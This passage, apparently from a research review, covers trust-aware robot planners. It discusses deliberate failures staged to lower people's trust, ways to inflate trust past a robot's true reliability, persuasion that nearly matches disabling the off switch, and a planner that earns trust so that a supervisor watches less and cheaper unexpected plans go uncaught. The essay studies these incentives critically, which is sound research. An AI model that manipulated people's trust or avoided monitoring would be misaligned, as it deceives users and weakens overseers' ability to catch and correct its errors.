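| Interventions on the can | 54% lower | 100% lower |
| Interventions on the glass | 31% lower | 71% lower |

The trust-POMDP teams scored significantly more in both trials because people stopped the robot less often. The effect, measured by Cohen's *d* (the difference between the averages in units of standard deviation), was moderate online and very large with the real robot. Chen and colleagues suggest that the online effect was smaller because some participants were not paying full attention and a video is less engaging than a robot in the room. The real-robot estimate of 1.5 is imprecise, though, because each group had only ten people.

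Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two robots. People stopped the myopic robot more often at the start, but those who let it take the glass or the can early gained more trust from seeing it succeed. Early successes had a larger effect on trust than later ones, which Chen and colleagues connect to the "primacy effect", a tendency to give people more credit for succeeding early. The trust-POMDP robot did better because it attempted the risky objects after people had seen it succeed with the safe ones, not because people trusted it more overall.

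Timing is also a problem for the model, which treats a success as having the same effect on trust whenever it occurs. The researchers used the real-robot data to refit the trust dynamics with separate values for the first two steps and the last three. The new policy moved the can at the second step instead of the fourth, because an early success with the can raised trust much more than a late one.

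The trials do not show how much of the gain came from estimating trust, because they had no third group in which the robot always took the safest objects first without modelling trust. Such a robot would have copied the most visible part of the trust-POMDP's behaviour and might have scored nearly as well with these five objects.

The trials also could not have produced overtrust, because the robot succeeded at every attempt. Testing what the planner does when extra trust would lose the team points requires a robot that can fail.

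### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues studied failure in simulation, using the fitted models to generate people's responses. They set the robot to drop the glass with probability 0.9, so the team did better if the person took it. At first the robot could lower trust only through genuine failures, and the payoff-maximizing policy started with the glass because people were most likely to intervene before they had seen the robot succeed.

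The researchers next allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. Under the new policy, the robot began with the can. If the simulated person let the robot take it, the robot concluded that trust was high, deliberately failed with the bottles and reached for the glass last. By then trust had fallen far enough that the person was likely to step in. If the person stopped the robot from taking the can, the robot concluded that trust was already low and reached for the glass at the third step, without deliberate failures.

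The rewards explain most of this sequence, which nobody programmed. The can reveals more about trust than a bottle does, and carries far less risk than a glass, which the robot nearly always drops. Letting the robot attempt the glass loses 7.8 points on average. Deliberately failing with a 0.3-point bottle is therefore worthwhile if it makes the person about 4 percentage points less likely to let the robot attempt the glass. With the original bottle reward of 1 point, the reduction would have to be about 13 percentage points, so cutting the reward made deliberate failure much easier to justify.

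For comparison, the researchers computed a policy that maximizes trust instead of payoff. This is the policy that reached for the glass first, when an intervention was most likely to hide the failure. Even if the person did see it, failing early did less harm, because people with high trust lose more of it when the robot fails. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, Chen and colleagues reported the following averages in the preprint and the journal version:

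| Version | Payoff-maximizing | Trust-maximizing | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | −1.36 | −1.65 | F(1, 19998) = 18.04, p < 0.001 |
| Journal | −1.33 | −1.67 | F(1, 19998) = 29.42, p < 0.001 |

Maximizing trust is therefore a different goal from maximizing payoff, even when the human and robot share the same reward. But the difference is small (*d* = 0.1 in the journal version), and it is statistically significant partly because 20,000 simulated runs are enough to detect very small effects.

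Deliberate failure also worked only some of the time. If the person always took the glass and the robot cleared everything else, the team would score 2.9, but the average was −1.36. Assuming the robot never dropped the can, that average and the rewards imply that simulated people still let it attempt the glass in between 17% and 55% of runs.

### How much the simulation supports deliberate failure

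The robot could not ask the person to take the glass. It had to reach for every object itself and could get help only by making the person worried enough to intervene. If it could have asked or gestured for the person to take the glass, it would have had little reason to drop any bottles, and the team could have scored up to 2.9 points. Deliberate failure was the best policy among the actions available to this robot, which doesn't make it the best way to correct overtrust.

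Chen and colleagues give two reasons for using it. Their robot arm could not speak, and people may disregard spoken warnings. They point out that Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but drivers who have seen the autopilot work well for thousands of miles may ignore the instruction. A failure that people see for themselves could plausibly be harder to dismiss, but the simulation did not compare failures with warnings.

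A deliberate failure also misleads people about the task in which it occurs. The robot can carry bottles, so dropping one makes the person's expectations less accurate for bottles, though more accurate for the glass. The planner represents trust as a single number, so it predicts that a dropped bottle will make people more cautious about the glass, but real people might generalize less.

The assumption that people do not expect the robot to deceive them matters more here than in the earlier trials. The trust dynamics model includes failure as an outcome, but not failure that the person recognizes as staged. Someone who noticed that the robot had dropped a bottle on purpose might also stop believing its successes, or might decide that it was capable and let it take the glass. The model also does not address the reverse case, in which the rewards favour more trust than the robot has earned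 and the same planner would choose actions to raise it.

### Deliberate failure in front of people

Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested the idea with human participants. They replaced the fitted model of the person with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model. Given a written description of the task and of what had happened so far, it predicted whether the person would trust the robot with the next object. In simulated table clearing, the best version of this planner matched the trust-POMDP without any new data on human behaviour. Both averaged a payoff of 6.17, with interventions on 35.2% of attempts to clear the glass.

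In the new experiment, a robot arm passed dirty kitchen utensils to a person washing up. It could pass a spatula, a whisk and a pair of scissors correctly every time, but always dropped the knife. A correct handover scored 1, a failed one −1 and a dropped knife −10. The robot could fail deliberately by offering the dirty end of a utensil. For safety, the 65 participants responded to recorded videos.

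One group saw a robot that passed every item as well as it could and left the knife for last. The other group saw a robot that followed the language-model planner. If the person let this robot pass the spatula and the whisk, it offered the scissors by the wrong end before trying to pass the knife.

| | Ordinary plan | Plan with deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Let the robot pass the knife | 21 (63.6%) | 9 (28.1%) |
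| Average payoff | −4.24 | −1.88 |

The difference in reward was statistically significant (p = 0.042). Eighteen of the 20 people who saw the staged failure then took the knife themselves, compared with one of the 15 who had seen the ordinary robot pass the scissors correctly. Failing with the scissors scores two points less than succeeding, so failing is worthwhile if it makes people at least 20 percentage points less likely to let the robot pass the knife. Across the two groups, the reduction was about 35 points.

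The planner's trust estimates were wrong for some participants, however. Five people in the second group intervened when the robot went to pass the whisk. The planner treated this as general distrust and sent the robot straight for the knife, predicting that they would intervene again, but all five let the robot try. They said the knife had a handle like the spatula's, which the robot had already managed, while the whisk's short handle looked harder to grip. Two others still trusted the robot with the knife after its staged failure with the scissors, because the scissors were a different shape from the other utensils. These judgements depend on the particular object, so neither a single level of trust nor a text description without shapes can represent them.

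This is better evidence than the simulation provided that a staged failure can prevent misplaced reliance. But the robot again had to attempt every object and could not ask the person to take the knife. Zhang and Soh leave verbal communication and other ways of reducing trust to future work.

### Showing limits without failing

A robot can also reveal its limits without failing at something it can do. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) replaces the single level of trust with the person's beliefs about each of the robot's abilities. The planner estimates these beliefs much as Guo and Yang's Beta model does, but it uses a separate pair of numbers for each action and weights successes and failures equally. It also estimates what the person can do and which goal they are pursuing.

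The model includes deliberate failures among the robot's actions, but the physical robot uses gestures instead. For example, it showed that it could not pick up small sweets by hovering its arm above them. The reward has an extra term for making the person's beliefs accurate, so the robot gains from revealing a weakness even when this does not help immediately.

Twenty-eight people played five rounds of a shopping game with either this robot or one running a standard planner. The robot could not pick up the sweets, and participants could not pick up a corrosive cleaning product. Among the 24 participants analyzed, teams with the new planner scored significantly more over the last three rounds (p = 0.002), and participants' beliefs about the robot's abilities became more accurate with practice. They also trusted it more at the end (p = 0.037), so revealing weaknesses did not lower overall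 trust. The new planner differed from the standard one in several ways at once, so it is unclear how much the gestures contributed.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists similar alternatives for reducing overtrust: moving in ways that express inability, showing users the situations in which the robot is likely to fail, and telling them that it is only partly reliable. It recommends structured first sessions in which people encounter these limits before they use the robot unsupervised. It also describes a difficulty for any planner that treats the robot's ability as fixed, as the trust-POMDP does. Hardware may wear out while a user's confidence grows through uneventful use, and single-session studies cannot detect this.

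### Asking for help

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) let the robot ask the person to take over by remote control before each attempt, an option it lacked in table clearing. The task resembled the grocery collection in Mangalindan and Srivastava's experiment. The robot's failures were real, and it succeeded in 97% of easy trials and 75% of hard ones. A success scored 3, a failure −4, a request for help 1 and an interruption 0.

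Trust in this model is either high or low. The researchers estimated how it changes from the behaviour of 33 people:

| Event | Low trust becomes high | High trust becomes low |
|---|---|---|
| Success, easy trial | 0% | 0% |
| Success, hard trial | 64% | 0% |
| Failure, easy trial | 0% | 71% |
| Failure, hard trial | 12% | 33% |
| Request for help, easy trial | 0% | 0% |
| Request for help, hard trial | 13% | 0% |

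Easy successes did nothing to restore low trust, which seems to conflict with the strategy of moving the bottles first. But a model with only two trust levels may miss small gains, and Chen and colleagues' participants reported more trust after successes with bottles. The estimate that asking for help can restore trust is the most interesting but also the least certain, because its standard error of 17 percentage points is larger than the estimate itself.

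In hard trials, people let the robot continue 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks for help in easy trials, and asks in hard ones unless it estimates the probability that trust is high at more than about 0.73. Mangalindan and colleagues interpret these requests partly as a way of building trust, but immediate reward is enough to explain them, because a planner that maximized only the current trial's reward would use nearly the same threshold. A hard attempt is worth 1.25 points on average if the person doesn't interrupt. When the probability of high trust is 0.73, the chance of an interruption lowers that value to almost exactly 1 point, which is the reward for asking.

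Eighteen people tried this policy and a robot that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 without it (p = 0.0007), and ratings on a trust questionnaire were 50.7 and 44.9 (p = 0.034). The gap in scores is much larger than the fitted model predicts. Calculations from the model's published values give an average score over the 40 trials of about 76 for the robot that never asked for help and at most about 79 for the trust-aware robot, even if trust stayed high throughout. Chance may explain part of this discrepancy, or people may have responded to requests for help in ways the model does not capture.

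The extra trust was useful and did not require misleading anyone. With these rewards, letting the robot continue is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 57%, and that chance was 75% even in hard trials. The planner that Mangalindan and Srivastava built for supervisors tracking a ball achieved a median score of 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked, and reduced total interruptions from 23 to 16.

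### Trust as a requirement and as a cost

In the earlier planners that maximize only the team payoff, trust matters because it affects what people do. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes trust part of the goal. Its trust-POMDP plans routes for an automated car whose driver can take over when a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck appears. The designer writes requirements instead of a reward function, using a formal language for statements about time and probability, and the planner finds the policy most likely to satisfy them.

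Yu and colleagues tested the method with 21 people in a driving simulator. In the main example, the car must visit three junctions in order, trust must never fall to the bottom of the seven-point scale, and on arrival there must be at least a 50% chance that trust is 6 or higher. The trust requirements set a minimum without considering how well the car handles trucks or pedestrians, so a driver who greatly overestimated the car would satisfy them. The language used to write these requirements could also set a maximum.

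*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, July 2026) presents a controller for a robot car that repeatedly merges into a human driver's lane. If the car always gives way, drivers learn to block it. Earlier controllers prevented this by behaving unpredictably, which made people yield but also made them uneasy. BAIT estimates the driver's hidden belief about whether the car will give way. Its cost function includes trust as one side of a trade-off, and can favour either keeping that belief uncertain or making the car easy to read. An adaptive version switches to unpredictable driving when fewer than 60% of its last five merges have succeeded, or when the driver seems to expect it to yield.

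Thirty people drove against three versions of the controller in a simulator, with 20 merges each. On a seven-point scale, median trust was 5 for the predictable version, 3 for the adaptive one and 2 for the unpredictable one. The adaptive version was about as effective as the unpredictable one at getting drivers to yield. It later ran on a real vehicle.

"Trust" means something different here. In the planner it stands for how readable the car's behaviour is, while the questionnaire measures whether people trusted the car to behave safely. The driver and the car also have conflicting goals, since each is trying to go first, so they don't share a payoff as in table clearing. The car gains when the driver is unsure what it will do, even though it could easily make its plan clear.

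## When the team's payoff favours more trust than the robot has earned

A planner that maximizes the team payoff does best when the person lets the robot act whenever the robot's attempt is worth more than an intervention. Whether the attempt is worth more depends on the rewards and the robot's reliability, not on whether the person's trust is accurate. When Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that nearly always drops the glass, a planner with this objective lowered trust. With a more reliable robot, the same objective can favour trust that exceeds the robot's reliability.

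### The value of extra trust

Consider a single attempt at a single object. Let *p* be the robot's reliability, *b* the probability of success that the person predicts, and P(*b*) the chance that the person stays put. The team receives *r*ˢ if the robot succeeds, *r*ᶠ if it fails and *r*ᴵ if the person intervenes, so the expected payoff is

P(*b*) × [*p r*ˢ + (1 − *p*) *r*ᶠ] + (1 − P(*b*)) × *r*ᴵ

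The part in square brackets is the value of the robot's attempt, V(*p*). Raising the person's prediction from *b* to *b*′ changes the payoff by

[P(*b*′) − P(*b*)] × [V(*p*) − *r*ᴵ]

The first factor is positive, because people stay put more often when they expect success. The sign therefore depends on the second factor, which contains *p* but not *b*. Extra trust raises the payoff whenever

*p* > (*r*ᴵ − *r*ᶠ) / (*r*ˢ − *r*ᶠ)

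This is true whether *b* is below, equal to or above *p*. Trust inflation begins when *b* passes *p*, but nothing in the objective changes at that point. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) separates the same two quantities in a model of office work. Workers decide whether to delegate based on how reliable they believe an AI is, while the quality of the result depends on its true reliability.

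With the table-clearing rewards, this gives thresholds of 0.75 for the glass, 0.67 for the can and zero for a bottle. The payoff therefore favours more trust with bottles even if the robot drops nine out of ten. The threshold also depends on how much an intervention burdens the person. If the person's effort in picking up the glass subtracted one point from the reward, the threshold for the glass would fall from 0.75 to 0.67.

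The table below applies Chen and colleagues' published rewards and choice rule to the glass. The figures are calculations, not experimental results. An accurate person predicts the robot's true reliability (*b* = *p*), and a fully trusting person is certain the robot will succeed (*b* = 1).

| Robot's reliability | Value of its attempt | Accurate person stays put | Payoff, accurate trust | Payoff, full trust | Effect of inflation |
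|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −1.8 | 14% | −0.26 | −1.71 | −1.46 |
| 0.70 | −0.6 | 35% | −0.21 | −0.57 | −0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 65% | 0.39 | 0.57 | +0.18 |
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 86% | 1.54 | 1.71 | +0.17 |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 95% | 2.86 | 2.86 | 0 |

When the robot's reliability is 0.8, a person whose trust matches that reliability stays put 65% of the time, and a fully trusting person does so 95% of the time. Inflating trust raises the team's payoff by about 0.18 points because the robot makes more attempts, each worth 0.6 points on average. The gain peaks at about 0.22 points when reliability is near 0.84, and disappears for a perfect robot because full trust is then accurate.

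When the robot is unreliable, the team's payoff favours too little trust instead of too much. If the robot succeeds 70% of the time, the team does best when the person is certain it will fail and always intervenes, which gains 0.21 points over accurate trust. For people who choose by this rule, the payoff is highest with complete trust if the robot's reliability is above the threshold, and with no trust if it is below.

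The formula describes the robot's incentive but not how the robot could act on it. Some signals preserve trust without any success by the robot. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, high trust had an estimated 0.88 probability of staying high after a delivery robot denied making a mistake.

### People who choose consistently

A perfectly rational person lets the robot act exactly when its attempt looks better than intervening. If they also predict the robot's reliability correctly, these are the cases where letting it act helps the team. No other level of trust can produce a higher payoff, so for a single task there is no incentive to inflate trust. If the robot succeeds with 80% of glasses, this person never intervenes and the team averages 0.6 points.

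The payoff still gives the planner no reason to keep trust at 0.8. Any prediction above 0.75 leads to the same behaviour, so full trust scores as well as accurate trust. If the person begins at 0.7, the planner scores higher by raising trust past 0.75 and loses nothing by overshooting.

The incentive therefore depends partly on how erratically people choose. Multiplying the expected score in Chen and colleagues' rule by a number *k*, before converting it into a probability, changes how erratic the choices are. Their rule corresponds to *k* = 1. With *k* = 5, people choose much more consistently, and inflating trust in the 80% robot gains only 0.03 points. The gain is also small when *k* is close to zero, because people then choose almost at random and trust hardly affects their choices.

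### Caution

People can also be consistent but too cautious. Suppose someone counts a broken glass as −18 points, twice the team's penalty of −9. They stay put only if they predict success with a probability above 0.86. With an accurate prediction of 0.8, they always take the glass themselves, and the team loses 0.6 points. Raising their prediction above 0.86 recovers the full 0.6 points, more than three times the gain from inflation with the noisy person.

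Some evidence suggests that people rely on machines too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering quiz questions with AI teammates, participants missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and abandoned a correct answer of their own for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. The two rates have different denominators. Strong teams tended to rely on the AI too little, and weak teams too much. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, people abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time.

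*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) shows what can happen when designers optimize a machine's signals for people who underuse its advice. Participants identified art periods, American cities, sarcasm and income levels, then saw advice with a confidence level. The advice was right about 80% of the time and its confidence was roughly calibrated, but people changed their responses only about half the time. When the researchers trained a model to predict these changes and used it to find the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers, the resulting confidence levels overstated how likely the advice was to be right.

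New participants who saw the inflated confidence were significantly more accurate (p = 0.009 across the American and British samples). British participants' accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on the art task and 1.7 on the cities task. American participants improved more on the tasks where the advice was more accurate, as the payoff formula predicts, because extra reliance helps more when the machine's answers are better. On the art task, people alone had been right 64% of the time, while the advice had been right 90% of the time.

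This was an on-screen adviser, and the optimization adjusted what it displayed instead of planning a sequence of actions. But the objective was the accuracy of the person's final answer, with no term for whether the person understood how accurate the adviser was. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical applications.

### One level of trust for unequal tasks

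The incentive to inflate trust remains even with consistent choices when a person holds one opinion of the whole robot. Suppose a robot succeeds with 95% of glasses but only 50% of cans, and the person predicts the average, about 73%, for both. This is above the can's threshold of 67% and below the glass's threshold of 75%, so the person lets the robot take the can and stops it from taking the glass. The published rewards imply an expected loss of one point for the team.

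If the robot raises the shared prediction just past 0.75, the person lets it take both objects, and the expected payoff rises to 1.4 points. The person's trust in the robot with cans is then at least 25 percentage points too high. The planner still raises trust because the gain from the glass exceeds the loss from the can. If the person had accurate, separate opinions of the two tasks, they would take the can, leave the glass to the robot and score 2.4 points. Helping the person distinguish between the tasks would therefore be better than inflating trust, but a planner that represents trust with one number cannot calculate this.

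The best level of trust also depends on the mix of objects. With three such cans and one glass, the losses from the cans outweigh the gain from the glass, so the team does best if trust is low enough for the person to take everything. This robot would benefit if the person trusted it too little with glasses.

Chen and colleagues' model is less extreme, since it gives each kind of object its own predicted success, but all the predictions rise and fall with the same trust level. Soh and colleagues found that trust carries over only partly between tasks, which suggests that the effect on real people would be smaller than in this example.

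### A robot that overestimates itself

The planner uses its own estimate of the robot's reliability, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot estimates that it succeeds with 80% of glasses, but the true rate is 60%. A person who judges the robot's reliability accurately will stay put 14% of the time and otherwise intervene. The robot treats these interventions as undertrust and calculates that full trust would gain the team 0.49 points, when it would actually lose the team 1.46. Raising trust only to the robot's own estimate of 0.8 would still lose the team 0.91 points.

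The loss is about eight times the 0.18-point gain from inflating trust when the robot is right. If the only possibilities are 80% and 60%, and the person's trust is accurate in either case, the robot would have to be about 89% sure of the higher figure for inflating trust to produce a gain on average.

AI systems often misjudge their own chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 programming tasks and had agents built on the same model estimate the probability that each finished solution was correct. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

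| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the agents to look for bugs instead of checking that the solution was correct made them less overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, it lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so the estimates were no more useful for telling them apart.

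*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) studied language models deciding whether to attempt tasks when failure was costly. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates of success, but poor because those estimates were too high. A trust-aware planner with an inflated estimate of *p* would have the same problem, and better planning would not correct it.

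Robots that learn to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements have similar difficulties. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that these systems' confidence did not match their success rate, and proposed two corrections. *CalVLA* (2026) describes robots that keep acting confidently after missing a grasp, and attributes this to training on demonstrations, which teaches a system to copy actions but not to predict whether they will succeed. It proposes training the system's confidence on the outcomes of the robot's attempts.

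### Costs missing from the reward

The reward may also be wrong. Suppose the glass is an heirloom and breaking it is really worth −20 points, but the designer entered −9. The robot succeeds 80% of the time, and both sides know it. An attempt is worth 0.6 points on average under the robot's reward, but −1.6 under the true penalty, and a person who knows this stays put only 17% of the time.

The robot calculates that full trust would gain 0.47 points, but it would actually lose 1.26. The robot can't distinguish this person from the overly cautious one who counts a broken glass as worse than it is, because both intervene more often than the reward function justifies. Inflating trust could correct a mistake or override a good reason, depending on a loss that the reward function omits, so the robot can't tell which by observing more interventions.

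The rewards for the five objects leave out some harms because they fall outside the task. A person who becomes too confident in the arm while clearing the table may later let it carry a hot pan or leave a child near it. The rewards also place no value on accurate beliefs, unlike the reward that Lee and colleagues gave their shopping robot.

### How far ahead the planner looks

Inflating trust can raise the team's payoff at first but lower it later. Suppose a robot with 80% reliability gains 0.18 points by inflating trust for one glass, and the person then discovers the exaggeration and lowers their prediction to 0.7. They then intervene too often, and each further glass earns 0.17 points less than it would with accurate trust. One such glass nearly cancels the gain, and a second turns it into a net loss. If the planner's model ends when the table is clear, it does not count what happens at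 the next meal.

People can learn to discount exaggerated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were right, using only the confidence it displayed. The AI was right half the time. In the first ten of 50 trials, participants who saw inflated confidence judged correctly 55% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw ordinary confidence. In the last ten, the two groups scored 87% and 86%. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end.

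These participants learned the correct answer after every trial. A person working with a robot gets less feedback, because they can't see whether the robot would have succeeded when they intervene, and the robot's choice of tasks determines which failures they see. If they don't notice the exaggeration, a robot that plans further ahead has a stronger incentive to inflate their trust, because the gain repeats with every glass.

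The best signal can also change when people's later judgements without the AI count. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. Between two rounds of unaided judgements, they saw the predictions of an AI with 94% accuracy. One group saw cautious probabilities that understated its accuracy, another saw well-calibrated ones and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. In the second unaided round, only the first group's calibration had improved, with its error falling by about a third. The study measured people's confidence in their own judgements, not their trust in the machine. Still, understated confidence was best for people's later calibration, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues found that exaggerated confidence gave the best answers while advice was available.

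### Formal results on a partner's beliefs

An AI assistant may not give a person full information even when the two share exactly the same goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which both have the same reward function. It proves that the best assistant must sometimes interfere, which means taking an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

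One reason is that people's choices are noisy. In their example, a person chooses between two options for a computer command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show a full manual with the exact values, or a short summary that identifies only the better option. With the same noise as in Chen and colleagues' rule, the calculated average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. A person who reads in the manual that the difference is only 1 point chooses wrongly 27% of the time. With the summary, they always expect a difference of 4 points, so they make that mistake less often.

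Emmons and colleagues proved that such a game exists for every level of noise, even when neither side has private information. As with trust inflation, the assistant gains by making the right choice look clearer than it sometimes is. But the summary is accurate, though incomplete, and a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs.

If people understand how the planner chooses what to show them and update their beliefs correctly, their predictions must match the robot's true success rate on average, so the robot could raise trust in some situations only by lowering it in others. Such a person would learn little about how well the robot handles the glass from watching it succeed with bottles if they knew that robots of every quality start with bottles. The robot can systematically inflate trust only if people misinterpret the evidence or do not know how the robot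 selected it. Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect deception, which allows for this, and few people who use a robot at home will know its policy.

Emmons and colleagues also found that an assistant may interfere with what a person sees as a substitute for telling them something. For example, an assistant that knows which software versions are compatible, but cannot tell the person, does best by hiding the incompatible ones from the list. If it can communicate freely and the person understands its messages, there is always an optimal solution in which it hides nothing for this purpose. A robot that could tell people its success rate with glasses would similarly have less need to influence them indirectly. The researchers note that, in practice, messages take time and people can misunderstand them.

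*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives an example in which a robot prefers that people hold false beliefs, even though they are fully rational. The robot's objective is to increase people's power to achieve their goals. Two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the robot can influence what each expects of the other. If both expect the other to defect, each person's best response is to cooperate, so both cooperate and each succeeds with probability 3/4. If their expectations are correct, one succeeds for certain and the other with probability 1/3. The mistaken expectations score higher on the robot's objective. These false beliefs are too pessimistic, but the example shows that rationality may not remove the incentive to mislead people when their choices depend on one another.

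*Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) considers self-driving cars that signal to human drivers through their movements. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits to a rule for revealing information, and the receiver interprets each signal with that rule in mind. Mun and colleagues report deriving the minimum trust the car needs to influence drivers transparently. That minimum comes from what the car needs to achieve, much like the trust requirements of a mission. However, the model treats trust as fixed, so the car cannot try to raise it, and the results come only from simulation.

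### Is inflation harmless when the goal is shared?

Trust inflation can reasonably be defended in a cooperative robot, which gains nothing at the person's expense. If the robot succeeds with 80% of glasses, a person whose trust is accurate but whose choices are noisy stops it 35% of the time, and they both lose 0.6 points on average each time. Exaggerated trust prevents most of these mistakes. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment, the people who saw exaggerated confidence gave better answers.

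The defence is sound for a single task if the robot's estimate is right, the reward is complete and the person has no further information. Even then, helping the person choose consistently is a better remedy than inflating their trust. A person with accurate trust who chooses consistently scores 0.6 points on average, while a fully trusting person who still chooses noisily scores 0.57. The robot could say that it succeeds with about 80% of glasses and that letting it try is worthwhile if its success rate is above 75%. This would address the faulty choice and leave the person's beliefs accurate.

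A more serious objection is that trust inflation weakens the person's check on the robot's errors. Suppose the robot succeeds with 95% of dry glasses and 65% of wet ones, half the glasses are wet, and only the person can see which. The robot knows its overall success rate is 80% and calculates, as before, that full trust would gain 0.18 points. But a person with accurate trust usually lets it take the dry glasses and stops it from taking the wet ones, which earns an average of 0.96 points under the same choice rule. With full trust, the person lets it take nearly all of both, and the average falls to 0.57. Inflation therefore loses 0.39 points, even though the robot's estimate of its average reliability is correct.

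The trust-POMDP cannot represent this loss, because its model of the person leaves out anything they notice about the particular attempt. In the model, an intervention therefore carries no information about whether the robot was about to fail. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person switch it off. If the person's decision is unrelated to the action's true value, as in the trust-POMDP, waiting for the person is never better than the best of the robot's other options. If the person decides rationally and has information that the robot lacks, waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

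In the same framework, a robot that is certain of an action's value should defer only to a perfectly rational person. Inflating trust has an effect similar to bypassing the off switch. For a glass with an 80% chance of success, the robot calculates that disabling interventions would raise the payoff from 0.39 to 0.6 points, and that full trust would raise it to 0.57. Persuasion would thus achieve about 87% of the gain from removing the person's control, even though the person could still intervene. The robot does not have to lie to persuade. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change decisions even if everything disclosed is true, and treats appropriate reliance, not maximum acceptance, as the goal of designing for trust.

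*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) confirms that the robot's uncertainty matters. It models a person with limited rationality who communicates preferences to a robot, and the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person values. In table clearing, uncertainty about whether the robot can handle the next glass also matters. A planner that treats its success rate as known, as Chen and colleagues' does, leaves out this reason to preserve the person's judgement.

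A human's ability to intervene is not always worth keeping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Putting an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible, because the child has little information that the car lacks and would probably use the switch badly. But an adult watching a robot reach for a wet glass may have the information the robot needs.

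## Building trust so that a supervisor monitors less

The person in the table-clearing task watches every move, so trust affects only whether they step in. A supervisor with other work also decides whether to watch at all. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2023) describes a planner for a robot that carries out a series of tasks for a supervisor who monitors it less as trust grows. Less monitoring benefits the team in this model because the robot can then use efficient plans that a watching supervisor might not understand and would probably stop.

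### Expected plans and cheap plans

The robot and the supervisor each have a model of the world's layout, the robot's abilities and the goal. When the models differ, the best plan in the robot's model may look wasteful or impossible to the supervisor. An explicable plan matches what the supervisor expects the robot to do. The planner scores each plan by its distance from the expected plan, so a score of zero means that the two match.

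For each task, the robot can choose a perfectly explicable plan, its own lowest-cost plan or a compromise between them. It can also explain a low-cost plan to make it explicable, but the explanation adds to the plan's cost. Zahedi and Sreedharan's demonstration and experiment used only the explicable plan and the lowest-cost plan.

### Trust levels as states

The planner chooses between plans by solving an MDP in which each state is a level of trust and each step is a whole task. The robot asks for the current level, so trust is not hidden as it is in the trust-POMDP. Zahedi and Sreedharan name a POMDP version as the natural next step, and Mangalindan and colleagues built a planner of that type for requesting help.

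At trust level *i*, the supervisor monitors the task with probability *ω*(*i*), which falls as trust rises. An explicable plan always raises trust by one level, unless it is already at the top. After any other plan *π*, the probabilities are:

- trust rises one level: 1 − *ω*(*i*)
- trust stays the same: *ω*(*i*) × *P*(*π*)
- trust falls one level: *ω*(*i*) × [1 − *P*(*π*)]

*P*(*π*) lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for plans closer to what the supervisor expects. Trust rises after an unwatched plan because the supervisor later learns that the robot reached its goal. The expected cost of a plan is

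(1 − *ω*(*i*)) × *C*(*π*) + *ω*(*i*) × *C*_watched(*π*)

where *C*(*π*) is the cost of carrying out the whole plan. The planner assumes that a supervisor who watches an unexpected plan will stop it at some point. *C*_watched is then the cost up to that point plus a penalty for not reaching the goal. The best policy has the lowest expected total cost over all future tasks, with later costs counting less.

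The robot therefore uses a less efficient but explicable plan now to reach a level of trust at which the supervisor is less likely to catch it using a more efficient one. The table shows the four trust levels in Zahedi and Sreedharan's experiment, each with its own task. They estimated the monitoring rates from participants' behaviour.

| Trust level | Cost of explicable plan | Cost of cheap plan | Chance of monitoring | Trust-aware robot uses |
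|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 8 | 6 | 72% | Explicable plan |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 64% | Explicable plan |
| 3 | 17 | 8 | 52% | Cheap plan |
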